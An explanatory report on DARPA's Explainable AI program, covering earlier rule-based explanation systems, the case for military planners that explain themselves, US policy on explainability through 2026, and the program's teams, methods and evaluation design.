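# DARPA's Explainable AI program and the military demand for planning systems that can explain themselves

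## What an explanation of a machine's plan is

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) gives its users reasons for its outputs. Navigation software that only recommends a detour does not qualify, but adding that the bridge ahead is closed would make it explainable, at least minimally. From 2017 to 2021, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research agency in the US Department of War (then the Department of Defense), funded a research program on such systems. The US government created DARPA in response to the 1957 launch of Sputnik, and the agency's stated mission is to create and prevent technological surprise. Its budget for fiscal 2026 is $4.3 billion.

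DARPA formulated the XAI program in 2015, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), a retrospective by people who worked on it. The agency issued its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (DARPA, 2016), on 10 August 2016, and work began in May 2017. The call asked for techniques that would let users understand AI systems, manage them and trust them appropriately, which means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. None of the research teams set out to explain a campaign plan; they worked on software that classifies items in large collections of data and on learned control rules for simulated vehicles.

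Gunning and Aha report in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that, by DARPA's definition, an explainable AI system should not only explain its rationale but also characterize its strengths and weaknesses and convey how it will behave in the future. This is a demanding standard, because a user can be satisfied with an explanation of one decision and still have no idea what the system will do next.

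Military staffs would want such an account when they compare courses of action, the candidate plans they put before a commander. According to Warrior Rising's *About the Military Decision-Making Process (MDMP)*, which restates US Army doctrine, the staff analyzes the mission, develops several courses of action, analyzes and compares them, selects the best and then writes the plan or order. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's handbook on the process describes staff members using what they learn to inform the courses of action and their recommendations. If a machine proposes a course of action, the staff will compare it with the others and will want to know why the machine produced this plan and not another. Researchers call the answer a contrastive explanation.

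### One supply run, three planners

A plan is a set of future actions, ordered or branching, meant to reach a goal, and a planner is any system that produces plans. Planners differ a good deal in what they leave for someone to explain. For example, a loaded truck weighing 25 tons has to get from a depot to an outpost. The bridge road takes 20 minutes, but the bridge can hold only 20 tons. The forest track takes 45 minutes.

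One kind of planner searches an explicit model, which is a written description of the task. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that contains the current state, the goals, the available actions and a cost function that gives each plan a number. The optimal plan is the one that reaches the goal with the lowest cost, C(π). Here C is 20 for the bridge road and 45 for the forest track, but the action "cross the bridge" requires a weight of 20 tons or less. The truck is too heavy, so the search discards every plan that uses the bridge, and the planner chooses the forest track. If the weight is changed to 15 tons and the search is run again, the planner chooses the bridge road. The reason for the route is therefore a line in a file that a staff officer can find, dispute and correct. However, "optimal" only means optimal in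 the model. If someone typed in the wrong load limit, the explanation will still describe accurately how the planner chose the route, even though it is wrong about what the bridge can carry.

A learned policy has no such file. A policy is a rule, often a neural network, that picks the next action based on the current situation. Engineers usually train one by reinforcement learning, or trial and error in a simulator with rewards for success. At the road junction, the network takes in numbers for weight, position and hour and computes a score for each turn, and the truck takes the turn with the highest score. Nobody wrote down the load limit, and there may not even be a plan in the sense just given, so an officer at the depot who wants to see the whole route has to run the policy forward in a simulator and record where the truck goes.

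Finally, a language model writes its plan as text, generating each word or word fragment from patterns it learned in other text. Given the order and a description of the roads, it may write that the truck should take the forest track because the bridge will not bear the load. The answer resembles the search planner's, but the language model generated the route and the reason by the same process, and nothing in that process guarantees that the load limit decided the route. Many models now write out intermediate steps first. Those steps influence what follows, but a model can also write plausible steps to justify a choice that had another source, such as a resemblance to orders in its training text. Engineers can also combine the methods, for instance by having a language model translate the order into an explicit model for a search planner to solve. They can then inspect the search, but the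 language model may have translated the order incorrectly.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

There are two broad ways to get reasons out of a learned system. The first is to build an interpretable model, whose workings are simple enough for a person to follow. DARPA gave the example of Bayesian rule lists, short sequences of if-then rules learned from data. The second is to add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the complex system has made its decision. Often that method trains a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the complex one. In its call for proposals, DARPA named this approach "model induction". It treats the system as a black box, observes which inputs lead to which outputs, and infers an approximate model that people can understand.

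An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the decision. It is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. The truck example shows how the two can differ.

Suppose that in the policy's training simulator, heavy trucks always left by day and light trucks always left at night. Heavy trucks that tried the bridge fell through it. Departure time therefore predicted failure as well as weight did, and the network could learn to respond to time alone. An engineer then fits a surrogate to the trained policy's logs and gets a single rule that sends trucks above 20 tons down the forest track and all others over the bridge. The rule reproduces every decision in the logs.

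| Truck and departure | In the logs? | Surrogate's prediction | Policy's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy, by day | Yes | Forest track | Forest track |
| Light, at night | Yes | Bridge | Bridge |
| Light, by day | No | Bridge | Forest track |
| Heavy, at night | No | Forest track | Bridge |

Any staff officer would accept the surrogate's rule, partly because the bridge really cannot carry a heavy truck. But the rule is false as an account of the policy, since weight played no part in the choice. A commander who believed it would not hesitate to send the first heavy truck out after dark, and the policy would route it onto the bridge. Checking the rule against the logs could not have exposed the mistake, because the two agreed perfectly, but a trial with a light truck at noon would have.

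DARPA allowed for either sort of explanation. It suggested in its call that richer methods might use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning, and it did not say in that passage that the story had to be true.

### How early systems explained themselves

Programs that reasoned with written rules did not need a surrogate. MYCIN, which a group at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise physicians on infectious diseases, stored its medical knowledge as if-then rules, each with a number for the strength of its inference. One rule concludes, with a strength of 0.8, that a round, gram-negative organism (gram-negative is a result of a standard laboratory stain) is *Neisseria*. The program worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism, to the rules that could achieve it and the facts those rules required.

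*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN answered a physician's questions about its reasoning. As MYCIN ran, it kept a record, called the history tree, of every goal, the rules it had tried and whether each had succeeded. In the sample consultation, MYCIN asks whether an infection was acquired in hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN prints the rule it is working on, in English: three properties of the organism are already established, and if the infection also began outside the hospital, there is strong evidence that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. Typing WHY again brings up the next higher goal. Typing HOW brings up the evidence for a particular fact, which for the gram stain is the physician's own answer to question 11. MYCIN could translate its rules into English because the programmers had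 built them all from 60 standard parts, each with its own template.

These answers were faithful because they displayed the rule the program was using. Its knowledge of how it scheduled rules was slightly less reliable, since the programmers had written it into the explanation routines by hand. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the project's look back at this work, traces the whole facility to a debugging command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. It concedes that MYCIN contained no knowledge of why a rule's conclusion follows from its conditions, so a physician could see that a rule applied without learning why anyone should believe it. In a later survey of 200 physicians, good explanation ranked as the most important requirement for a consultation program. That finding concerns what physicians would accept and leaves open whether explanations improved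 their decisions.

By the 1990s some builders of explanation systems were criticizing rule traces. Johnson (1994), in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, judged that traces tend to fail because they contain too much implementation detail and too little information about the subject. The agent was a simulated fighter pilot, and more than 6,000 rules fired during a typical run, too many for a printout to be useful. After a mission, Johnson's system, Debrief, restored the recorded situation, disconnected the decision program from the simulator and ran the decision again. Then it deleted facts one at a time and reran it. If the program now selected a different action, the deleted fact had mattered. Seven of these reruns were enough to explain the decision to use weapons. Two established that the other aircraft was relevant, and five identified which of its properties were, including that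 it was hostile and that the rules of engagement allowed an attack. Debrief could also name an action that the pilot would have taken had the situation been slightly different.

Debrief produced its explanations after the fact, but it experimented on the original decision program rather than an imitation of it. In the truck example, the same procedure would have shown that changing the hour switches the route while changing the weight does not. Johnson notes that the method may overlook a decision that depended on something being absent, and where either of two facts would have sufficed, deleting them one at a time can hide one or both. Fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve found the explanations extremely helpful for checking the agent's behavior, though Johnson gives no measurements. The engagements involved only one aircraft against one or two, and an operation with many units has far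 more facts and combinations of facts to delete.

The label "explainable AI" comes from work on a training game for infantry officers. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) describes Full Spectrum Command, in which an officer commands a company of about 120 simulated soldiers. The officer fills in a grid that assigns each platoon a task for each phase of the mission. The software then breaks these tasks into smaller ones. "Clear building" becomes "secure building perimeter" and "assault building", and the assault is broken down into clearing floors and then rooms. In the review after the mission, the officer can click on a soldier and choose from a menu of five questions, about the platoon's mission, progress, organization, strength and ammunition.

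The answers came from a log of events and a set of sentence templates, not a chain of inferences. They could report that the squad was securing the perimeter before the assault, but not why it did that first, because nobody had put the reason into the software. The developers also took out the explanations of what squads and smaller teams were doing, partly to keep officers' attention on their platoons and partly because those explanations exposed behavior that departed from Army doctrine. Explanations are often expected to help users catch a system's faults, but here the developers removed explanations that did reveal faults. To supply the missing reasons, van Lent and colleagues proposed an automated planner that would derive behavior from first principles, so that behavior and explanation would come from one source and be sure to match. The Army's evaluation of the game reported nothing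 specific about the explanations. The plan under review was also the officer's own, and the software explained how its soldiers were carrying it out.

Learned models then took over much of the field, leaving the old method with little to work on. According to DARPA's 2016 account, symbolic systems had cost too much to build and had failed to handle the complexity of the real world, while machine learning succeeded by constructing models in its own internal representations. An engineer can keep an exact log of every multiplication that led a neural network to send the truck down the forest track. But the numbers in the middle layers have no labels such as "load limit", so there is nothing for a template like MYCIN's to translate. Gunning and Aha add that the old traces had also fallen short of what users needed, because a summary of a system's inner workings is not by itself a sufficient explanation.

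Planners that search an explicit model still produce a readable trace. Full Spectrum Command, for example, found its soldiers' routes by searching a map of connected points. The component that chose the course of action therefore determines how much of the older method a military staff could still use. In its call, DARPA concentrated on learned policies, but it expected real autonomous systems to contain planning modules too and anticipated that explanations might have to cover both.

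## The case that warfighters must understand their AI partners

In the introduction to its 2016 call for proposals, DARPA said it expected machine learning to produce systems that perceive, learn, decide and act on their own, and that the armed forces would need these "artificially intelligent partners". However, it warned that the systems would be less effective if they could not explain their decisions and actions to their users.

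The word "partners" is part of the argument. A soldier needs no explanation from a rifle, because the soldier decides where to aim it. But a system that picks its own route or proposes a course of action makes choices that a person used to make, and a commander would ordinarily expect to hear the reasons for them.

### The argument step by step

Written out as premises and a conclusion, DARPA's argument looks like this:

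1. The Department of Defense faces tasks that call for systems able to decide and act with some independence.
2. The most effective of these systems rely on machine learning, and people find their workings the hardest to understand.
3. Anyone who depends on a system's decisions, recommendations or actions needs to understand the reasons for them, in order to trust the system appropriately and manage it.
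4. A system that cannot give its reasons leaves that need unmet, so its users get less out of it than its raw performance would allow.
5. Therefore the department needs systems that perform well and can also explain themselves.

The case rests mostly on the claim that people who depend on a system need to know its reasons. DARPA went from the dependence to the need with a "therefore" and no supporting argument, and the inference is doubtful as a general rule. Pilots depend on engine-control software every time they fly, but few of them could say why it adjusted the fuel flow a moment ago.

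DARPA's two examples support a narrower and stronger claim. In the first, software recommends items for an intelligence analyst to investigate further. The analyst has to weed out the software's false alarms and judge whether each remaining item supports or contradicts the hypothesis under study. In the second, a test operator has to decide how and when to use a new autonomous vehicle. Conditions in the field often differ from the design specifications, and commanders will want to use the vehicle for missions that nobody anticipated.

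Both of these people must decide what to do with the machine's output, in circumstances its designers may not have foreseen. The pilot, by contrast, does not have to approve each fuel adjustment, and the manufacturer has tested the engine across the conditions it will meet. So the defensible premise is that a person who must accept, amend or reject a machine's output, in conditions that may be new, needs to know the reasons for it.

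A commander choosing between courses of action fits that description closely. The commander is responsible for the choice, and no test will have contained the same enemy, ground and forces. DARPA did not make this argument about campaign plans, though. In DARPA's examples, the analyst judges one item at a time and the operator judges one vehicle, whereas a campaign plan contains many choices that depend on each other. The commander still needs reasons for the plan, but a method that can explain a single classification may not be able to provide them.

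The claim that systems will be less useful if they can't explain themselves is a prediction about people, and DARPA planned to test it. Under the evaluation procedure in the call, users would perform a task with the system's explanations, and the evaluator would measure how the explanations affected their performance. DARPA allowed that the effect could be positive or negative. The next section covers the results.

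### Six questions for a machine

In November 2017, six months into the work, program manager David Gunning presented a chart of the program's purpose. The side marked "today" shows a trained system that labels a picture as a cat, with a probability of 0.93, and a user with a task to perform and six questions. The side marked "tomorrow" shows a system with an explainable model and an explanation interface, and the user has six answers. DARPA paired the questions and answers as follows.

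| The user's question today | What the user can say tomorrow |
|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | I understand why |
| Why not something else? | I understand why not |
| When do you succeed? | I know when you'll succeed |
| When do you fail? | I know when you'll fail |
| When can I trust you? | I know when to trust you |
| How do I correct an error? | I know why you erred |

"Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" are about a single decision, and the second requires a contrastive explanation. The questions about success, failure and trust are about the system's behavior over many cases. An answer to one kind of question may not help with the other. For example, the chart's sample explanation, that the animal has fur, whiskers and claws, is a fair answer to "Why did you do that?", but a user can't learn from it which cats the system tends to miss.

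The last row of the chart offers less than the user asks for, since someone can know why a system erred without being able to correct it. DARPA acknowledged in the call that correcting mistakes would be beyond most machine learning techniques of the time, and the slides list the ability to correct errors as "extra credit".

In the slides, an operator would send simulated vehicles on a series of missions, hear an explanation of their behavior in an after-action review, and then decide which tasks to delegate to them in future. A commander needs the explanation of a plan earlier, before approving it, so the reasons must refer to events that have not happened yet.

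### Four uses for an explanation

People who call for explainable systems want explanations for at least four purposes, which they sometimes conflate. An explanation that serves one purpose well can be useless for another.

The most familiar reason to want explanations is to catch errors. In an interview for AFCEA's *AI, Please Explain Yourself*, Gunning described an image classifier meant to tell wolves from huskies. When researchers examined which parts of the pictures it was using, they found that it relied on snow, which appeared in all the wolf photographs and none of the husky photographs. The classifier got most answers right, but for a bad reason. A planner's explanation can also expose a mistake. If the planner reports that it avoided a bridge because the bridge holds only 20 tons, an engineer who inspected the bridge yesterday can point out that the figure is out of date. But the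 explanation has to be faithful, because one like the surrogate rule in the truck example would have hidden the policy's fault from anyone who relied on it.

Users also want to know when to rely on a system. Someone who knows the classifier relies on snow can predict that it will go wrong on a husky in winter, including huskies it has never been shown. The chart's questions about success, failure and trust concern this kind of prediction. Testing competes with explanation most directly here, since a tester could have found the same weakness by trying the classifier on huskies in the snow. Those who think testing is sufficient base their argument on that possibility.

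Adapting a plan when events change is different, because the machine may have made no mistake. Suppose the planner has sent the heavy truck down the forest track, and engineers then strengthen the bridge to carry 30 tons. An officer who knows that the load limit decided the route can see at once that the order is out of date and that the truck could save 25 minutes, but an officer who has only the route cannot. If the planner is within reach, the officer can enter the new limit and run it again, but a unit that has lost contact with its headquarters has to work with whatever came with the order. Armies have long included the purpose of a task in the order so that subordinates can change the task to serve the purpose. DARPA came close to describing this use when it wrote about unanticipated missions, but none of the six questions covers what should change in a decision when the facts behind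 it change.

Finally, a commander may have to answer for the decision. When the Pentagon released an AI strategy in November 2023, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks said that humans would remain responsible for the use of deadly force (Demarest, 2023, *Pentagon debuts new data and AI strategy after Biden's executive order*). A responsible commander must be able to give reasons to a superior or an investigator, even for a decision that turned out well, and "the computer recommended it" is a poor reason. DARPA's chart leaves this purpose out too. DARPA argued for explanations as a way to get more use out of machines, but a system could be very useful to a commander who had no way to justify what it did. This purpose also carries a risk that the others lack, because an explanation that is plausible but not faithful can be good enough for a report even though it would fail anyone who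 used it to catch errors.

### Commanders already act on advice they cannot check

One objection is that commanders have always acted on advice they do not fully understand. A commander who approves a river crossing relies on a weather forecast, an intelligence estimate and an engineer's figure for the strength of a bridge, but cannot rework the forecast or interview the informant behind the estimate. If acting on this advice is responsible, it is hard to see why a machine's advice should have to meet a higher standard.

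Defenders of explanation can reply that the commander can question the staff officer and hold that officer responsible. The commander can ask the engineer where the figure of 20 tons came from, whether anyone has looked at the bridge since the spring floods, and what would happen to a truck weighing 21. The answers, and any hesitation in them, show how much the engineer knows. Gunning expected operators to want the same of machines. He told AFCEA that when an unmanned vehicle returns from a mission, the operator will want a "debrief" on why it succeeded, failed or turned around. Unlike a planning system, the engineer also has a reputation and a career to lose, and therefore a reason to check the bridge before speaking.

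The reply is right that machine advice differs from staff advice, but its two parts support different remedies. On questioning, officers need more than a machine that answers. A language model will answer as many questions as an officer types, but its answers may be plausible without being faithful. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, warn that operators may defer too much to current models because they produce articulate recommendations, with precise coordinates and ranked targets. A model can state a guess in the same tone as a measurement, whereas an engineer who is unsure will often sound unsure.

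Even if a planner explains its plan perfectly, the plan has no author whom the commander could reprimand or relieve. Some person has to take responsibility for it: the commander who approved it, the officer who ran the planner, or the officials who certified the planner for use. An official might certify a planner based on its test record, without knowing why it produced any particular plan. Commanders trust their engineers partly on similar evidence, their training and past performance. So the reply shows that commanders need someone to question and someone to hold to account, but it leaves open whether the planner itself has to do the explaining.

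### What the rules asked for before 2026

Official policy on military AI often uses words such as "traceable" and "explainable," which can refer to two very different obligations. A rule may require a system to explain each output, so that an officer who receives a plan also receives the reasons for it. Or it may require the department to document how it built and tested the system and to train the people who use it, which the department can do even if the system never explains a recommendation.

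The Pentagon's AI ethical principles, which the secretary of defense adopted on 21 February 2020, call for documentation and training. They require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, and their full wording appears in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). To be traceable, AI capabilities must be developed and deployed so that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding of the technology", of how developers made it and of how it operates, with methods, data sources and documentation open to audit. The principle binds the department in all its uses of AI, so it covers a campaign planner as well as a missile. But it requires personnel to understand only the technology, not each decision. In the truck example, the department could comply by documenting the training simulator and teaching officers the policy's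 strengths and limits, without anyone finding out why the policy chose the forest track on a given day. The department also decides which personnel are "relevant" and how much understanding is "appropriate".

Directive 3000.09 is the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. It binds the whole department, including the military departments, the Joint Staff and the combatant commands, and it applies from a weapon's design through its use. The department's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required the interface to give operators "traceable feedback on system status", but the accompanying list of design requirements did not mention explanation. The 2023 revision changed "traceable" to "transparent" and required designers to use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", to a degree that fits the consequences of an unintended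 engagement.

This is the strongest American wording on explanation, and it still falls short of what DARPA had in mind. It requires the technology and its data to be "explainable by" personnel, so the explanation comes from people rather than the system. An engineer who can describe how a target-recognition network works and what images it was trained on would seem to satisfy the clause, even if nobody can say why the network picked out a particular vehicle. The directive also requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, for example by showing which actions the system will perform and which are left to them, but this doesn't tell them why the system will act.

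The directive's scope matters more to military planning than its wording, because it excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Of these two American policies, only the 2020 principles therefore apply to software that proposes a course of action to a staff. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. That change would bring targeting software under the directive, though probably not a tool for comparing supply routes. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, sees the push to put AI into weapons as exposing a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

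NATO members have endorsed a principle of explainability and traceability for military AI, which they put into effect through their national rules. Britain's Ministry of Defence governs its use of AI through a directive called JSP 936.

### What changed in 2026

On 9 January, the secretary of war issued a new AI strategy in a memorandum to the department's senior leaders, ordering an "AI-first" force and launching seven flagship projects (Department of War, 2026). One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The department is thus pursuing the kind of planner that DARPA's teams never studied. Nothing in the public memorandum requires these agents to explain their plans. The closest provision is for a separate project on deterrence, which is supposed to deliver "interpretable results", a phrase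 the secretary did not define.

The secretary also redefined "responsible AI" as models without ideological tuning that interferes with truthful answers, and without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The new definition does not mention traceability. The secretary did not repeal the 2020 principles, but instructed the department's chief AI office to align all existing AI policy guidance with the memorandum. A new Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that does not come from statute. That presumably includes the requirements of the 2020 principles and Directive 3000.09, since both are department policy. The memorandum's list of "blockers" to be eliminated covers data sharing, testing, certification, contracting, hiring, and other policies that slow experimentation and fielding. The last category is broad enough to include almost anything.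 Defense One (2026) read the strategy as counting responsible AI and ethical considerations among the blockers, though the memorandum does not name them.

Behind these orders is the secretary's view that delay will hold military AI back, whereas DARPA expected a lack of explanations to do so. The secretary wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". Kane and Chaudhry welcome the removal of old barriers but are closer to DARPA on trust. They argue that if nobody has mapped how a model fails, operators learn not to trust it and then bypass it in the field. However, they recommend better evaluation and training, and do not ask that models explain themselves. They also report that the department missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of the flagship projects and has not said where the projects stand.

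On 5 June the president signed a memorandum on AI for the whole national security enterprise, which includes the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), these agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum contains definitions of all four terms:

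- Reliable means that the system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- Robust means that it keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including some outside its intended use.
- Steerable means that people can shape its internal behavior to pursue a given set of objectives.
- Controllable means that people can monitor its operation and outcomes and correct it where necessary.

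An agency could demonstrate each of these properties by testing and monitoring a system, without explaining any of its outputs. A planner that reliably sent heavy trucks around weak bridges would pass even if nobody knew how it did so. The president kept much of what official policy usually pairs with explanation. Agencies must test and validate their systems, and officials are to draw up a curriculum that teaches personnel what current AI can and cannot do. Commanders also remain accountable, although the passage on accountability concerns civil liberties, surveillance, censorship and ideological bias rather than military decisions in general. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum does not assign the assurance work to an office or fund it.

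The same memorandum rescinded its Biden-era predecessor, National Security Memorandum 25. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. The president also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. The update must be consistent with the memorandum's policy. Under the four required properties, the department may keep or drop the word "explainable", so the future of the 2023 clause depends on how the department words the update.

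Congress has been considering a rule that comes closer to requiring reasons for individual decisions. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write into law the requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the existing review of autonomous weapons. Systems would have to let human operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control. They would also have to supply adequate monitoring data and "maintain records of target selection data and logic". The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

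Unlike the 2020 principles and the 2023 directive, the clause on records would apply to each selection of a target. An investigator could read a search planner's record, but a neural network's might be only a log of calculations, unless the department or the courts read "logic" to mean something a person can follow. The clause would also not cover most of a campaign plan, since choosing supply routes or the timing of an advance does not involve selecting a target. One advantage over the older policies is that the clause, as a statute, would be outside the Barrier Removal Board's authority.

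Cooper and Burke (2026) noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by 15 October the full House had passed its version of the bill, while the Senate text they were comparing it with was still the committee's. A week later, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress was still urging legislators to put robust safeguards for military AI into the final act.

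## What the DARPA programme built and found

To test its prediction about explanations, DARPA needed working systems and experiments on the people who used them. At a briefing for bidders in August 2016, DARPA said it expected to fund 8 to 12 teams, each at about $800,000 to $2 million a year. Each team was to include specialists in machine learning and in how people interact with computers.

DARPA chose eleven development teams. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory served as evaluator. In the 18-month first phase, the development teams demonstrated their systems on problems of their own choosing. DARPA set aside the remaining 30 months to compare the systems.

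The problems came from two areas, data analytics and autonomy, which match DARPA's examples of the intelligence analyst and the test operator. Gunning and Aha describe the teams' methods and early test problems.

| Team | Source of the explanations | Area and test problems |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Extra networks trained to explain; a model of what the user believes | Both: simulated driving, StarCraft II, questions about images |
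| Charles River Analytics | A causal model learned by experimenting on the system | Both: video games, pedestrian detection |
| UCLA | And-or graphs | Both: robots in virtual reality, networks of video cameras |
| Oregon State | An explanation network for each decision network | Autonomy: strategy games |
| PARC | A cognitive model linking the network to terms people use | Autonomy: simulated drone flights |
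| Carnegie Mellon | Policies designed to be explainable; tracing choices to training data | Autonomy: video games, service robots |
| SRI International | Attention mechanisms that pick out evidence | Analytics: questions about images and films |
| Raytheon BBN | Neurons labeled with concepts | Analytics: questions about images and video |
| UT Dallas | Probabilistic logic models | Analytics: activities in video, such as cooking |
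| Texas A&M | Simple models that mimic deep ones | Analytics: social media and news |
| Rutgers | Training examples chosen to teach the user | Analytics: images and text |

Much of the work involved video games or answering questions about pictures. PARC's simulated drone flights came closest to a military mission, but the software controlled only one aircraft.

### Three ways to explain a learned system

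DARPA's "deep explanation" strategy keeps the neural network but adapts it so that people can name some of its parts. Raytheon BBN's system, EQUAS, uses this strategy to answer questions about pictures. A neural network consists of many small units called neurons, each of which outputs a number. Engineers can show the network a large set of pictures in which people have outlined the objects, and label a neuron "wheel" if its output rises wherever there is a wheel. When the network later identifies a bicycle, the software checks which labeled neurons were active and reports that the object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars. EQUAS can also highlight the relevant parts of the picture, show similar cases from its training data and explain why it ruled out other answers.

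Labels like these give the software something to translate into English, as MYCIN's rules once did. But a neuron that responds to wheels may also respond to dinner plates, and an active neuron may have had little influence on the answer. Labelling is harder for planning because nobody can outline an enemy's intentions in a photograph. Engineers would need another way to find the neurons that represent those intentions, if there are any.

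A team can instead build an interpretable model from parts that people can read. UCLA's team used and-or graphs. In such a graph of the supply run, "supply the outpost" is an "and" node whose three branches, load, travel and unload, are all required. "Travel" is an "or" node with two branches, the bridge road and the forest track, and the truck needs only one of them. The system keeps a parse graph, which records the branch it took at each "or" node and how confident it was.

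UCLA's software uses the parse graph to answer questions at three levels. It can describe the parts that make up an action, predict what would have happened if the system had acted differently, and explain why the chosen action was worth taking. An officer could therefore ask what the system predicted would happen on the bridge road. UCLA applied these graphs to robots doing daily tasks in virtual reality. Gunning and Aha call this task planning, and it was probably the nearest the program came to explaining a plan. However, the graphs rely on features that neural networks extract from images, so a graph can show that the system avoided a bridge but not why the network classified a particular shape as one.

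Model induction experiments on the original system without altering it. Charles River Analytics, a company in Massachusetts, led a team that developed one such method, CAMEL. It resembles Johnson's Debrief, which deleted facts and reran a simulated pilot's decision, but CAMEL had to work on neural networks instead of written rules. The researchers choose concepts that a user would recognize, such as the position of an enemy in a video game. They change one while holding everything else constant, record what the agent does, and repeat with other changes. From the results, the software learns a causal model that links the concepts to the agent's actions. The aim is to tell a user, for example, that the agent turned west to avoid an enemy and would have kept going if the enemy had not been there.

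CAMEL needs those concepts because a network's inputs are usually too fine-grained to serve as reasons. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021), the team's account of its work, gives the example of a vision system that fails to detect a pedestrian. The system takes in pixels, but a useful explanation would be that it would have detected the pedestrian in brighter clothing. Experiments on individual pixels can lead to the wrong conclusion about the clothing.

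Even an accurate causal model does not determine which explanation to give the user. A decision can have many true explanations, because a large change in one fact may alter it, and so may small changes in several. Druce and colleagues borrow an example from philosophy in which flowers die because nobody watered them. Either the gardener or the Queen of England could have saved them, but people accept only the gardener's failure as the explanation. The team knew of no general way to automate that judgment. The problem would be worse for a campaign plan, which depends on far more facts than a move in a video game.

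### The agent that had no reasons

Charles River's team first tried CAMEL, its explanation software, on an agent that played Amidar, an Atari game in which the player scores by covering the lines of a board while dodging enemies. The agent could finish all or most of the first level. Sometimes it moved towards an enemy and turned away at the last moment, which looked like a tactic. But CAMEL produced no sensible explanations, and after much debugging the researchers began to suspect that the problem was in the agent.

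Researchers ran the game with fewer enemies and then with none, marked parts of the board as already covered, and moved the player to other positions. The agent's score collapsed every time, even though removing the enemies should have made the game easier. It had memorized good moves for the situations it usually met, without learning any general rule about enemies or unvisited lines. The only true explanation for a move was therefore that training had linked it to that situation.

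Other learning algorithms showed the same weakness when the researchers altered the environment, although more varied training helped. In the game CoinRun, agents trained on 10,000 versions of the environment coped with 80% or 90% of new versions, depending on the algorithm. The team also tried MuZero, a DeepMind algorithm that plans ahead using a learned model of its environment. On the simple task of balancing a pole, MuZero did better than the other two algorithms for up to 50 steps, the furthest ahead the researchers had set it to predict, but came second over the full 500 steps. The researchers thought MuZero was probably easier to explain, but they lacked the computing power to run it on the more complex games.

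The Amidar episode supports DARPA's premise, because trying to explain the agent led the team to a fault that did not show in its scores. But the team needed tests on altered boards to confirm the fault, so the episode also supports those who would rely on testing. For military planners, the finding is mainly a warning that a system can produce good plans in every exercise its developers have run and still lack reasoning that would carry over to a new situation.

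### How DARPA measured an explanation

DARPA did not think software could score explanations reliably without people. Gunning and Aha list the effects that the evaluators wanted to measure in users, as well as the quality of the explanation itself and the accuracy of the underlying system:

- *Satisfaction* is the user's own rating of how clear, complete and useful the explanation is.
- *Mental model* is the user's understanding of the system, which researchers can test by asking what it will do in a new situation.
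- *Task performance* is how well the user does the job that the system is supposed to support.
- *Appropriate trust* is whether the user relies on the system at the right times.

An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another. In the truck example, an officer might be fully satisfied with the surrogate's rule and still predict wrongly where the policy would send a light truck at noon. A study that measured only satisfaction would count the explanation as a success.

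Users can also understand a system without getting better at the task. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare tested explanations of software that looks for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in medical images. The software explained a diagnosis by showing examples from its training data. It chose them using a theory of teaching to find the few cases from which a learner would best infer what the model has learned. According to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, slides by Turek, the program's last manager, radiologists could predict the software's answer better than they could predict the condition itself.

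IHMC's psychologists connected the measures in a diagram. An explanation changes the user's mental model, a better mental model can improve performance, and the user comes to trust the system appropriately. The evaluation plan included four experimental conditions, which would help to show where an effect came from:

| Condition | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| Control | The best available system that cannot explain itself |
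| Without explanation | The explainable system with its explanations switched off |
| Partial explanation | The explainable system with some features of its explanations removed |
| With explanation | The explainable system with an explanation for every output |

If users did better with explanations than without them, the improvement was due to the explanations. If the explainable system with its explanations switched off did worse than the control, making it explainable had probably reduced its performance. The partial-explanation condition could show which features of an explanation mattered. The same design would work just as well for testing planning software, although a staff would need a way to score plans whose outcomes nobody can observe.

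### Two plans that DARPA gave up

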